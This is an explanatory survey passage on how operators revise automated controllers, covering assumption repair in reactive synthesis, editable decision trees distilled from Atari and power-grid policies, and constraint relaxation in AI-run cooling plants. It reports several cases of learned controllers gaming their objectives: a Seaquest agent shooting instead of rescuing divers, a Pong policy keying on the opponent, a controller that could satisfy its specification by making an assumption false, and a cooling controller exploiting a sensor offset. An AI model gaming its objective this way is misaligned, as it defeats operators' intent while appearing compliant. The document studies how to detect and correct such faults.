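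### From a counterstrategy to a yes-or-no question

A core helps an operator decide which requirement to give up. A counterstrategy can also show what would have to change in the surroundings for the robot to meet all its requirements. DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, used counterstrategies to propose new assumptions for a user to approve. Their program works as follows:

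1. It divides the workspace into cells, models how each command moves the robot between them, and attempts synthesis.
2. If synthesis fails, it computes a counterstrategy and finds the deadlocks. It then works backwards to find the positions from which the robot can no longer avoid them.
3. For each such position, it proposes an assumption that the sensor will not come on next, together with a rule that keeps the robot from entering that position while the sensor is on.
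4. It converts the assumptions into a distance and asks the user to accept or reject them.
5. If the new counterstrategy has no deadlocks but still contains a livelock, it proposes an assumption that the environment will give the robot a chance to make progress infinitely often, and asks again.

DeCastro and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the room 2 task on a grid of 1-metre cells. In four cells near room 2, a robot heading for the room can no longer avoid entering it. One of the resulting assumptions is □((x5 ∧ S) ⇒ ○¬sen), which means that if the robot is moving south in cell 5, the sensor is off at the next step. The farthest of the four cells is 1 metre across and 2 metres up from the cell where the robot enters the room:

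distance = √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 metres

The user therefore reads that the sensor must never come on once the robot is within 2.2 metres of room 2. This sentence is stricter than the formulas, because it also rules out the sensor coming on while the robot could still turn away. If the sentence is true, the assumptions are too, but a user who finds it unrealistic may reject assumptions that would have held.

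The rule in step 3 that restricts the robot is essential. Without it, using only the assumption about cell 5, the program found a controller that could drive the robot towards room 2 while the sensor was on. The proof still held because the assumption required the sensor to switch off before the robot arrived. If the sensor detects people, the robot would be driving towards somebody and relying on them to leave.

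The larger demonstration was a simulated factory with a stockroom and two workstations. The robot had to keep visiting all three but avoid occupied stations, and it could steer but not stop. The program took 17 minutes to find revisions for 2,040 states of the counterstrategy. It then asked the user to accept that station 1 never becomes occupied while the robot is within 1.32 metres of it, and that station 2 never does while the robot is within 1.44 metres. In a third prompt, it asked the user to accept or reject livelock revisions without describing them. After the user accepted all three, the program produced a controller, and the simulated robot completed its rounds.

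*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) notes that different assumptions can rule out the same counterstrategy. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) removes assumptions that later ones have made redundant, so the user has fewer to check. But the logic cannot determine which of the remaining assumptions are true. For the original room 2 robot, "the sensor is never on" solves the problem just as well as "the sensor is off infinitely often", even though the sensor may come on every working day.

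### Making an assumption true

Accepting the three prompts produces a controller and a proof, but someone can still step into station 1 when the robot is 1 metre away and unable to stop. The proof remains valid because it covers only runs in which nobody does this.

Somebody therefore has to make the assumption true. They could fit a gate that keeps people out of station 1 whenever the robot is within 1.32 metres, the distance given in the prompt. Alternatively, they could buy a vehicle that can brake, which changes P, and run the synthesis again. The new controller might need a weaker assumption or none. If neither option is practical, the operator should reject the assumption and drop the visits to station 1.

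The assumption also needs monitoring, since gates break and people prop them open. A monitor can detect that station 1 has become occupied when the robot is 1 metre away, but too late to keep the robot out. It can't replace the gate, but it can show that the gate has failed and stop the robot from making another round. A better monitor would check the gate itself and keep the robot at a distance whenever the gate is open.

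The assumption that the sensor is off infinitely often is harder to monitor. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) that nobody can ever observe a violation of such an assumption, because the event may still happen later. An operator can replace the assumption with a deadline, for instance that the sensor never stays on for more than ten minutes. A timer can check this deadline, which implies the original assumption.

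Once an assumption fails, the specification may no longer constrain the controller. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the controller can stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy the specification. They argue that a good controller should keep meeting its requirements as well as it can, and they review several methods for this, each with gaps.

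A controller can also satisfy its specification by making an assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets hurt, and then injures a player. The livelock assumption in the grid example carries the same risk. It requires that, infinitely often, the robot is in certain cells near room 2 and the sensor is off at the next step. A robot that never entered those cells would make the assumption false, and could then satisfy the specification without visiting the room. DeCastro and colleagues therefore discard any livelock assumption that the robot's own strategy can falsify.

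Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, include a general test for this problem. They replace the robot's requirements with an impossible one:

environment assumptions ⇒ false

If the robot can still win this game, it can only do so by forcing the environment to break an assumption. Their software also checks the finished controller for loops from which the robot can never reach its goal, and blocks deployment if it finds one. This check is needed because some of their realizable specifications produced controllers with such loops. They tested several ways of specifying how a robot retries failed actions, and only one gave usable controllers in all six comparisons, which covered four kinds of task. They also flew a quadcopter using controllers produced by their software.

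### After an assumption fails

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that engineers may choose assumptions to make a specification realizable rather than to describe the real environment. Their method starts from a record of a system whose environment has violated an assumption. It weakens the assumption enough to allow the recorded behaviour, and weakens the requirements only if it cannot otherwise find a controller.

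One of Georgescu and colleagues' examples is an arbiter, which gives two devices access to a shared connection. The original assumption is □a, that the connection is never locked, but then somebody locks it. An earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the requirement to grant no access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues show that the arbiter can keep all its requirements under the weaker assumption □◇a, that the connection is unlocked infinitely often.

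This repair is better in theory, but the record contains no evidence for the new assumption. A finite record of a locked connection could come from a lock that opens a minute later or one that never opens. Someone still has to find out who locks the connection and whether they always unlock it.

In five case studies, the method preserved every original requirement. For a mine pump, it explored 4,571 candidate specifications, and Georgescu and colleagues consider the search too slow to run after a failure. They suggest preparing repairs in advance for foreseeable failures. They leave for future work the question of how stakeholders should choose between repairs that preserve different requirements.

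*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot new skills instead. In one example, a robot carries a full cup under the assumption that the cup can become empty only on a table. The cup becomes empty on the way, which violates the assumption, and the robot is not allowed to take an empty cup into the area ahead. A language model proposes a new movement that takes the robot back, and a synthesis tool checks that the task is now realizable despite the violation. The method was demonstrated on 12 violations. This repair gives the robot a new way to respond, which accepting an assumption does not, provided that the real robot can carry out the movement as modelled.

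Language models are also making controllers easier to compute. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), reasoning models write a controller, and a model checker tests it against every behaviour the specification covers, returning counterexamples until the design is correct. This approach outperforms dedicated synthesis tools. The benchmark collection contains 1,586 specifications, and the competition's records do not show whether 709 of them are realizable. A faster tool helps an operator who wants to try several revisions, but each proof still depends on the assumptions.

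### Explaining a controller that exists

A realizable specification can still produce a surprising controller, because the synthesis program fills in whatever the specification leaves open. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Explainable Reactive Synthesis*, make the result easier to follow by adding requirements one at a time. After each addition, their program makes the smallest set of changes that repairs the current controller. It justifies the changes with counterexamples, which are runs of the old controller that break a requirement and are eliminated by the changes.

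Another example is an arbiter with two clients. The arbiter must never grant access to both clients at once, and it must eventually grant every request. A controller that alternates between the clients meets both requirements, but it grants access even when neither client has asked for it. A third requirement rules out grants without a request. The program first removes the automatic grant to client 0, but then this client never gets access, so the program adds a state in which the arbiter grants client 0's requests. After five changes, the controller meets all three requirements.

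This explanation is faithful because it describes the changes that produced the final controller. It also shows an operator what each requirement adds to the design, which helps the operator decide whether to keep that requirement. However, the explanation depends on the order in which the requirements arrive, so a different order could give a different explanation of the same specification.

### Whether operators can judge assumptions

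DeCastro, Baumeister, Meng, Conner, Georgescu and their colleagues evaluated their methods on example specifications, simulations or robots, but none tested whether operators accept the right assumptions and reject the wrong ones.

*Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that turns candidate assumptions into questions for its user. Every "yes" adds an assumption, and the questions continue until synthesis succeeds or the user has rejected them all. The evaluation used crowdsourced instructions for sorting and stacking cubes to test how well the system translates language into logic. It did not test judgments about whether an assumption is true. The procedure also encourages users to accept assumptions, because agreeing gets the robot moving while refusing leads to another question or no controller, and automation bias would increase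 this pressure.

The best evidence about people concerns their understanding of the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports several years of user studies on how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, and notes that a synthesis tool will apply a misunderstood property without a safeguard. Distances in metres avoid some of these misunderstandings, but a user can understand that station 1 must stay empty while the robot is within 1.32 metres and still be wrong about whether it will. To measure such errors, an experiment would have to present operators with true and false assumptions about a workplace they know and count how many false ones they accept.

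## Editing a learned controller after reading its rules

The controllers in the previous section came from a written specification, so an operator could revise them by changing a formula and rerunning the synthesis. Many controllers have no such specification. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a plant by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step it reads the plant's state, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. In the notation of the tank example, the simulator corresponds to the plant model P, the reward to the goal G, and the policy to the controller K.

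The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can read its rules from its many numerical weights. It normally comes without a proof that it behaves correctly, and the reward may not capture what people want. A network can therefore score well for a reason that nobody intended, and an operator can't tell this from the score. An operator who could read the rules might notice the fault and correct it. In 2024, two research teams that shared members tried this on Atari video games.

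### Turning a network into a short program

Policy distillation trains a simple policy to imitate a complicated one. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turn a trained network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Their method, INTERPRETER, works as follows:

1. The program discards readings that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down. In the submarine game Seaquest, this leaves 54 of 172 readings.
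2. It plays the game with the network for 10,000 steps and records the network's action in each state.
3. It adds the difference between every two readings, so that a single test can ask how far the paddle is above the ball.
4. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's action, with a limit on the number of leaves, the end points that hold the actions.
5. It lets the new tree play, records what the network would have done in the states that the tree reaches, and fits another tree to all the data so far. After ten trees, it keeps the one that plays best.
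6. It converts this tree into if-else statements in the programming language Python and merges redundant branches.

The fifth step is needed because a tree that makes small mistakes drifts into states that the network never visited, and it has to learn to recover from them. The third step also matters because, on the Atari games, even large trees fell well short of the networks when they tested only one reading at a time.

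The whole process takes a few minutes. Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. They failed on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper, and on the game Tennis. For Tennis, Kohler and colleagues made two 32-node trees, one for each side of the net, and combined them with a hand-written test of which side the player is on. The combination beat a single 64-node tree.

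The finished tree runs in place of the network, so its rules determine the action, whereas the fitted approximations in the opening section only describe another controller. But a rule can accurately describe what the controller does and still make little sense to a reader. For example, one test in the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. An operator can calculate the result but can't easily tell why it should matter.

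### One new rule and one changed variable

According to its manual, the aim of Seaquest is to rescue as many divers as possible. The game gives no reward for each diver saved, but it does reward killing enemies, so the network learned to shoot and didn't bring the divers it had collected to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the start of a 32-node program:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

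The rule sends the submarine up whenever the first diver's position reading is positive. The program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

This is a large improvement for one line of code, although a single diver counts as a success under this measure, while the goal in the manual is as many as possible. Because the rule comes first, it also prevents any other rule from applying while its condition holds, so the submarine can't shoot or move sideways on its way up. An operator who added a rule like this to a plant's controller would have to check which protective rules the new rule bypasses.

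The second edit concerned Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The distilled program has six conditional tests, and one of them uses the opponent's vertical position:

`if Enemy.y <= 0.25: return "LEFT", else: return "RIGHT"`

In this version of the game, LEFT moves the paddle down and RIGHT moves it up. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its vertical position is 99.9% correlated with the ball's. The network had learned to rely on the opponent's position, and the tree copied this. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` and changed nothing else. The edited program did as well as before in the ordinary game and kept its score in a modified game where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball.

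The threshold of 0.25 could stay because the two readings are nearly interchangeable. If both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

standard deviation of their difference = √(2 × (1 − 0.999)) ≈ 0.045

The readings therefore almost always fall on the same side of the threshold, and the original and edited rules choose the same action. The fault affects the score only when the opponent stops following the ball, so nobody could have found it by watching ordinary games.

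A third program shows how an edit can have side effects. Kohler and colleagues distilled a human expert's schedule for fertilising simulated maize into a decision tree. The schedule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of nitrogen at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree reproduced every action, but several of its tests subtract the days since planting from an amount of nitrogen, and one of them has a threshold of −17.5. If the nitrogen reading is the total applied so far, the difference is 27 − 45 = −18 on the day of the second dose and 62 − 80 = −18 on the day of the third, so one threshold can pick out both days. If an operator then raised the first dose to 37 units, the difference would not reach −18 until day 55, and the second dose would come ten days late. The tree therefore matches the expert's date-based schedule only as long as nobody changes a dose.

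### Retraining with different inputs or rewards

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues were the first to find the fault in Pong, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Their controllers, called SCoBots, make decisions in stages that a person can inspect. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. The second calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and a distillation program converts it into a decision tree.

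In one Pong position, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary networks fell to about the level of random play. Maps of the most important parts of the image, a popular kind of post-hoc explanation, had not revealed this reliance on the opponent. For the ordinary networks, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible.

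With SCoBots, a person can correct such a fault by removing an object, a property or a relation from the inputs and training the controller again, without editing any rule. After Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs, the new controller could play Pong whether or not the opponent was visible.

Alternatively, the person can add a term to the reward:

extra reward = sum of (weight × relation)

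In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Adding a reward based on the distance to the joey produced a controller that completed the level every time. Skiing penalises elapsed time at every step but counts the gates only at the end, so the controller can't easily learn which moves helped. Extra rewards for approaching the gates and for speed raised its scores to human level, while controllers without them did worse than random play.

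| Change | Example | What it corrects | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a rule | Use the ball's position in place of the opponent's | That rule, immediately | The inputs and reward that produced the rule |
| Remove an input and retrain | Hide the opponent from the controller | Every use of that input | The reward, and shortcuts through other inputs |
| Add a reward term and retrain | Reward progress towards the joey | The incentive behind the behaviour | Misleading inputs, and any flaw in the new term |

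Editing a rule changes K, while adding a reward term changes G. Removing an input changes neither P nor G, but it limits the information that K can use. The choice matters most when somebody next trains the controller. The Seaquest reward still favours shooting, so a newly trained network would probably fail to rescue the divers again. Somebody would then have to add the rule to the new tree. An extra reward for rescues would still apply, but its weight would have to be large enough to compete with the points for shooting.

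Removing an input can also discard useful information. Without its opponent's position as an input, the Pong controller can't aim away from the opponent, and wins with steep shots that are hard to return. Retraining also takes longer than a hand edit. The SCoBots trained on 20 million frames of each game, which took 7.5 hours on average. Any rule may change during retraining, so the operator has to reread the whole tree, whereas a hand edit leaves the other rules as they were. None of the three changes comes with a guarantee. The researchers checked them by playing more games, including the modified ones they had thought to try.

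### Whether other people can make the edits

The researchers chose all of these changes themselves. Delfosse and colleagues removed the inputs they considered unimportant and simulated the expert's feedback. Kohler and colleagues already knew what was wrong with the Pong program when they edited it. The results show that someone who knows the fault can correct it in one line, but they do not show that an operator would find the fault by reading the tree.

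The games are also much simpler than most plants. Both teams took the objects' positions directly from the game's memory, so the controllers had almost perfect readings. Delfosse and colleagues tested network versions of their controllers with 5% of objects missing and small errors in the positions, and performance dropped noticeably in only one of nine games. They did not test missing concepts in the same way. For example, their list of objects doesn't describe the walls of a maze, which a controller needs in Ms. Pac-Man.

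Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy on how well they could understand and trust each one, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings, but nobody edited a policy or operated anything. The instructions also said, "You do not have to carefully read them", so the ratings measure how readable the policies look at first sight.

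Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, did let users edit a tree. Their 50 participants played Overcooked, a game in which a person and a program cook soup together, for four rounds in each of two kitchens. They were split into five groups of ten:

- One group could edit the program's decision tree between rounds, up to a limit of 16 leaves.
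- Another saw the tree but could not change it.
- A third played with the same tree without seeing it.
- A fourth had a tree that the program itself retrained between rounds.
- The last group played with a neural network.

In the larger kitchen, people who edited the tree scored significantly higher than people who only saw it, but in the smaller kitchen the difference was not significant. Seeing the tree without being able to edit it had no measurable benefit over not seeing it.

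The neural network still did better than the trees in general, although its lead over the edited trees in the larger kitchen was not significant. The network had started ahead in that kitchen, where it averaged 295 points with simulated partners, compared with 171 for the tree and 408 for a simple hand-written strategy of sharing ingredients. Ratings of the editing interface varied widely. In the larger kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more.

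With ten people per group, the study can detect only large differences. The original trees were also tiny, with two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, so participants may have improved them by adding their own ideas about cooking. The result supports letting people edit a controller, but it is weak evidence about whether they can diagnose a fault in a long one. Later work has not settled this. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), for example, describes a method that learns readable rules for choosing the next job in a schedule, but leaves studies with people to future work.

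### Making the rules shorter

Since 2024, much of the research has focused on shortening the rules. A decision tree has to repeat the same tests in every branch that needs them. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) avoid this repetition by using predicate decision diagrams, which store the repeated part once and let several branches lead to it. Their program puts the tests in a fixed order, merges identical parts and removes impossible paths, such as one that requires a temperature to be both below 19 and above 20.

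For a benchmark controller called 10rooms, the number of tests fell from 8,648 in the tree to 344 in the diagram, but this was exceptional. Across 25 controllers, most of them computed from formal models, the diagrams were 16% smaller than the trees on average. Eight stayed the same size and some grew, in one case from 2,490 tests to 3,635.

Merging also means that one edit can affect the controller in several situations. In the 10rooms diagram, this is true of 211 of the 344 tests, which have more than one branch leading to them. That helps if the same fault occurs in every situation affected, but an operator may have only one in mind. The program also saves space by allowing any action in states that the original controller doesn't cover. If new equipment later takes the plant into such a state, the diagram will still supply an action, but nobody has checked whether it is a good one.

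Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, shorten trees further by accepting a small, guaranteed limit on lost performance:

|value of the tree − value of the best controller| ≤ ε

The value might be the probability of reaching a goal safely from the starting state. A program called a model checker calculates this probability for each finished tree, using a formal model of the plant. If the loss is greater than ε, the tool simplifies less and tries again.

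In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it sliding south. A decision tree that exactly represents the best controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out choices that don't matter, such as those for squares the robot never visits, reduces it to 21. Allowing a small loss in performance (ε = 0.001) reduces it to five, and the rule becomes "go up to the edge, then right to the edge, then down". With ε = 0.01, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 benchmarks, compared with 15 benchmarks when it allowed no loss.

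An operator has to choose ε with the failure rate in mind. If the best controller fails in 0.1% of runs, a tree with ε = 0.01 may fail in up to 1.1%, or eleven times as often. As in the tank example, an override can also put the plant in a state that the guarantee doesn't cover, for instance if an operator moves the robot by hand to a square that the tree leaves out.

After a hand edit, the model checker could calculate the new tree's value before anyone uses it. The Atari edits had no equivalent check. But this check requires a formal model of the plant, including the probabilities, and people often use reinforcement learning because no such model exists.

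Without a model, the remaining option is to run the edited tree and measure the result. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, do this automatically, starting from trees made with INTERPRETER's distillation method. Their best-performing algorithm removes rarely used nodes, runs the shorter tree and accepts the edit only if the reward stays above a minimum. It records each accepted edit with the measured reward, so a later reader can see what changed and what it cost. The minimum is

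min(max(previous reward − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Here Δ is the loss allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest acceptable reward, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Because the test compares each tree with the previous one, small losses can add up until the reward reaches Φ. The table shows part of the record for a simulated moon lander.

| Leaves | Mean reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
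| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree's reward had fallen by 42% when it reached 116 leaves, but it recovered much of that loss by 32 leaves. Rewards for individual landings varied widely, with a spread of ±164 points at 116 leaves. If this is a standard deviation, even an average over 100 landings would have a standard error of about 16 points, so the test could easily lead operators to accept a harmful edit or reject a harmless one.

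Some tasks also seem to need more rules than anyone could read. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned only about half the network's reward. Ringer and Tokic did not test their trees on people, and acknowledge that leaf count is an imperfect measure of readability.

### A readable controller for a power grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applies distillation to a task closer to an operator's work. A grid controller can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines, generators and loads connect inside a substation, which redirects the power without cutting anyone off. The paper's simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and the controller can choose among 219 actions.

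They trained a neural network and recorded its choices in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. They then fitted a decision tree with 199 nodes and 100 leaves. The first test checks how one element is connected at its substation. The longest path has 18 tests, but a single leaf, which prescribes reconfiguring substation 8, covers 89.6% of the recorded samples. Most of the smaller leaves do the same for substation 3.

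| Controller | Simulated three-week periods completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No action | 3 |
| Neural network | 37 |
| Decision tree | 59 |

The tree did much better than the network it was meant to imitate, although it chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. A random forest of 100 larger trees agreed with the network in just 63.3% of states but also completed 59 periods. Agreement with the network is therefore a poor guide to how well a distilled controller will perform.

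The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, whereas the tree relies mainly on how the substations are connected. The tree would therefore be a misleading explanation of the network, but as a controller it can be judged on its own rules. Those rules may suit operators, who often think in terms of connections, but they may work badly when the same connections occur with different power flows.

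In one simulated period, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this didn't count as a failure, and it wasn't visible in the total reward. Dmitruka and Freivalds say the tree is not safety-certified. They call for separate safeguards, including filters that block dangerous actions, checks on what would happen if equipment failed, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar states.

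An operator could try to prevent the overload as in Seaquest, by adding a rule by hand at the top of the tree that applies when a line is close to its limit. But the right action for that rule depends on how power would flow through the grid after the switch. The tree doesn't contain that information, so the operator would need a model of the grid to choose the action and test it.

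## Relaxing constraints in automated building cooling

The power-grid controller ran only in a simulator, but companies already use learned controllers to run real cooling plants. These controllers rely on neural networks, which have no readable rules for operators to edit, so the people in charge adjust the constraints instead. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in two trials run by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems.

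### Two chiller plants

In a chiller plant, chillers cool water for air conditioning, cooling towers release the heat outdoors, and pumps move the water. Most plants follow a sequence of operations, a fixed set of rules for which machines run and at what setpoints. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics. The best settings change with the weather, the demand for cooling and the age of the equipment, so fixed rules tend to waste some energy.

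The learned controller chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. One of the plants cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's sequence of operations ran the plant on alternate days, so the weather was similar for both. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex.

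This is a fairly demanding comparison, because engineers had tuned the conventional rules before the trials. But neither trial covered a whole year, and the savings were larger in cool weather and at low demand, when the machines have spare capacity. The engineers also kept changing the system, including its constraints, during the trials.

### Filtering the candidate actions

The facility managers' requirements became 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The controller applied them as follows:

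1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 constraints on settings. A typical constraint of this kind is that a chiller's setpoint may be at most 42°F (5.6°C).
2. Ten neural networks, trained on the plant's own records, predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. The controller discarded every combination that it predicted would break a constraint on readings, such as a water temperature of at most 45°F (7.2°C).
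4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising but less certain one, to gather data.

For an upper limit, the third step used this test:

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

If the networks predict an average water temperature of 44.2°F with a spread of 1.0°F, the controller adds the two and gets 45.2°F. It rejects the action because this total exceeds the 45°F limit, even though the average is below it. An empty list of candidate actions can therefore mean either that the constraints conflict or that the predictions are too uncertain. In the second case, more data would solve the problem, so there would be no reason to relax a limit.

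The controller handed the plant back to the sequence of operations when no candidate remained or when it broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Either company could also switch it off by hand. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before the controller could take over again. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter a setting before passing it to the equipment.

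The fallback, a conventional sequence of operations, kept the plant running but didn't resolve the conflict. It did not have to obey the new constraints, and Luo and colleagues found that it sometimes broke them. If the constraints leave no permitted action, it must break at least one. It is safer only in the sense that people have long experience of what it does.

### Revising the list

Engineers from the companies wrote the first list of constraints with the facility managers. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to state every limit in advance as a formula. Some formulas were complicated. For example, the upper limit on one temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and others chosen by the facility manager.

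The list turned out to be too strict in several places, which the engineers discovered in different ways:

- **The controller produced no action.** The engineers traced the problem back through the filter, narrowed it down to a group of conflicting constraints and worked out a fix with Trane. They were doing by hand what the planning tools do when they search for a minimal unsolvable subset.
- **The conventional rules did something that the list prohibited.** The engineers regularly compared the two controllers' decisions. Several times they found that the sequence of operations had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. They relaxed those constraints with Trane.
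- **Both controllers kept breaking the same limit.** Some limits were so tight that neither controller could respect them, and the engineers corrected these with Trane as well.

If the conventional rules have already taken an action, the plant evidently coped with it, which is useful evidence for allowing it. But the rules took it in particular circumstances and alongside particular settings, whereas a relaxed constraint applies in every situation the formula covers. A controller that minimises energy may also take the action far more often than the old rules did.

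Luo and colleagues describe the revisions as joint work and the process as error-prone. They do not say which constraints they relaxed, who had the final say, or whether a relaxed constraint had to pass any test before it was put into use. They were more exacting about the neural networks. Early versions predicted the records well but ignored the settings, because the conventional rules had rarely varied them. Such a network gives every candidate the same prediction, so the filter passes all of them or none. The engineers therefore wrote tests based on a few dozen known relationships, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

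The trials also can't show whether relaxing the constraints saved energy. The savings grew over time, which Luo and colleagues think may reflect more data, software fixes or autumn weather. Wider limits could have contributed too, but the trials were too short to test any of the changes separately.

A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to relax it. The water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which still gave a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did satisfy the constraint as written. If the pipe sensor was the faulty one, however, the water was actually at 47°F, two degrees above the limit.

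### An invented example: four actions and three constraints

The following example is invented, though two of its limits resemble ones from the trials. A plant has two chillers. One is running, and the other stopped an hour ago. The afternoon is getting hotter, and the controller must respect three constraints:

- Supply water: the water leaving the plant is at most 45°F.
- Rest: a chiller that has stopped stays off for at least two hours.
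- Load: no chiller runs above 90% of its capacity.

| Action | Chillers running | Setpoint (°F) | Predicted supply water (°F) | Load per chiller | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 44 | 45 | 97% | Load |
| B | 1 | 45 | 46 | 93% | Supply water, load |
| C | 1 | 46 | 47 | 89% | Supply water |
| D | 2 | 44 | 45 | 49% | Rest |

No action satisfies all three constraints, but dropping any one of them makes an action available, so the three form a minimal unsolvable subset. Suppose the load limit protects the chiller's motor and nobody is willing to change it. The operator can then raise the water limit to 47°F, which permits action C, or shorten the rest period to one hour, which permits action D.

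Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so rooms may become humid within hours. This matters more in a clinic than in a shopping centre, but people will notice and the operator can quickly restore the old limit. The new limit will also apply on days when there is no conflict. Chillers generally use less energy when they make warmer water, so the controller may run close to 47°F for much of the year.

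Shortening the rest period keeps the rooms comfortable but lets the chillers start more often, which wears out their compressors. The damage could take months or years to appear, and temperature and energy readings might look normal until then. The change would therefore probably look successful in a three-month trial that measured energy and comfort.

As in the planning studies, a program can find both repairs but can't choose between them. The operator may not need a lasting revision. They could approve one early start this afternoon, which is an override. They could also leave the plant under the conventional rules for an hour, after which the rest period ends and action D becomes available. If the same conflict returns every hot afternoon, the plant may need more cooling capacity.

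### Google's move from advice to direct control

The controller in the Trane trials grew out of a system that Google built for its own data centres, where cooling demand is steadier. At first, Google's software only made recommendations. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, told Data Center Knowledge (2014) that engineers should still review a neural network's recommendations. With a system developed with DeepMind in 2016, operators still vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves.

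By 2018, Google had let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the idea came from operators' feedback. The operators had learned from the system's recommendations, for instance that spreading the cooling over more machines can be better than concentrating it on a few. But implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres* (Young, 2018), Google operator Dan Fuenffinger said that automation also allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

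The operators wrote the constraints that the system applied to its own choices, and the local control system checked each instruction again on arrival. They could switch from AI control back to conventional rules at any time. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that they could also watch the system at work and see its confidence level for a change. A confidence level helps an operator decide when to step in, but it doesn't show which prediction or limit led to the choice.

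Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They measured it against the plants' past performance, whereas Luo and colleagues compared two controllers on alternate days, so the larger figure doesn't show that Google's system was better. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) likewise cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve. Google had deliberately accepted smaller savings by keeping the system within narrow limits, which it planned to widen as the technology matured.

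Direct control changes how operators can learn from a controller. When operators carried out the advice themselves, they read every proposal before acting on it and could ask for a reason or refuse. A controller that picks 12 settings every five minutes, as in the Trane trials, makes 3,456 choices a day, and nobody can examine them all. Operators can still learn from the results. Fuenffinger was struck by how the direct controller used winter conditions to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. But operators have to work out the reason for a surprising result afterwards, and they can easily miss a change that has no visible effect.

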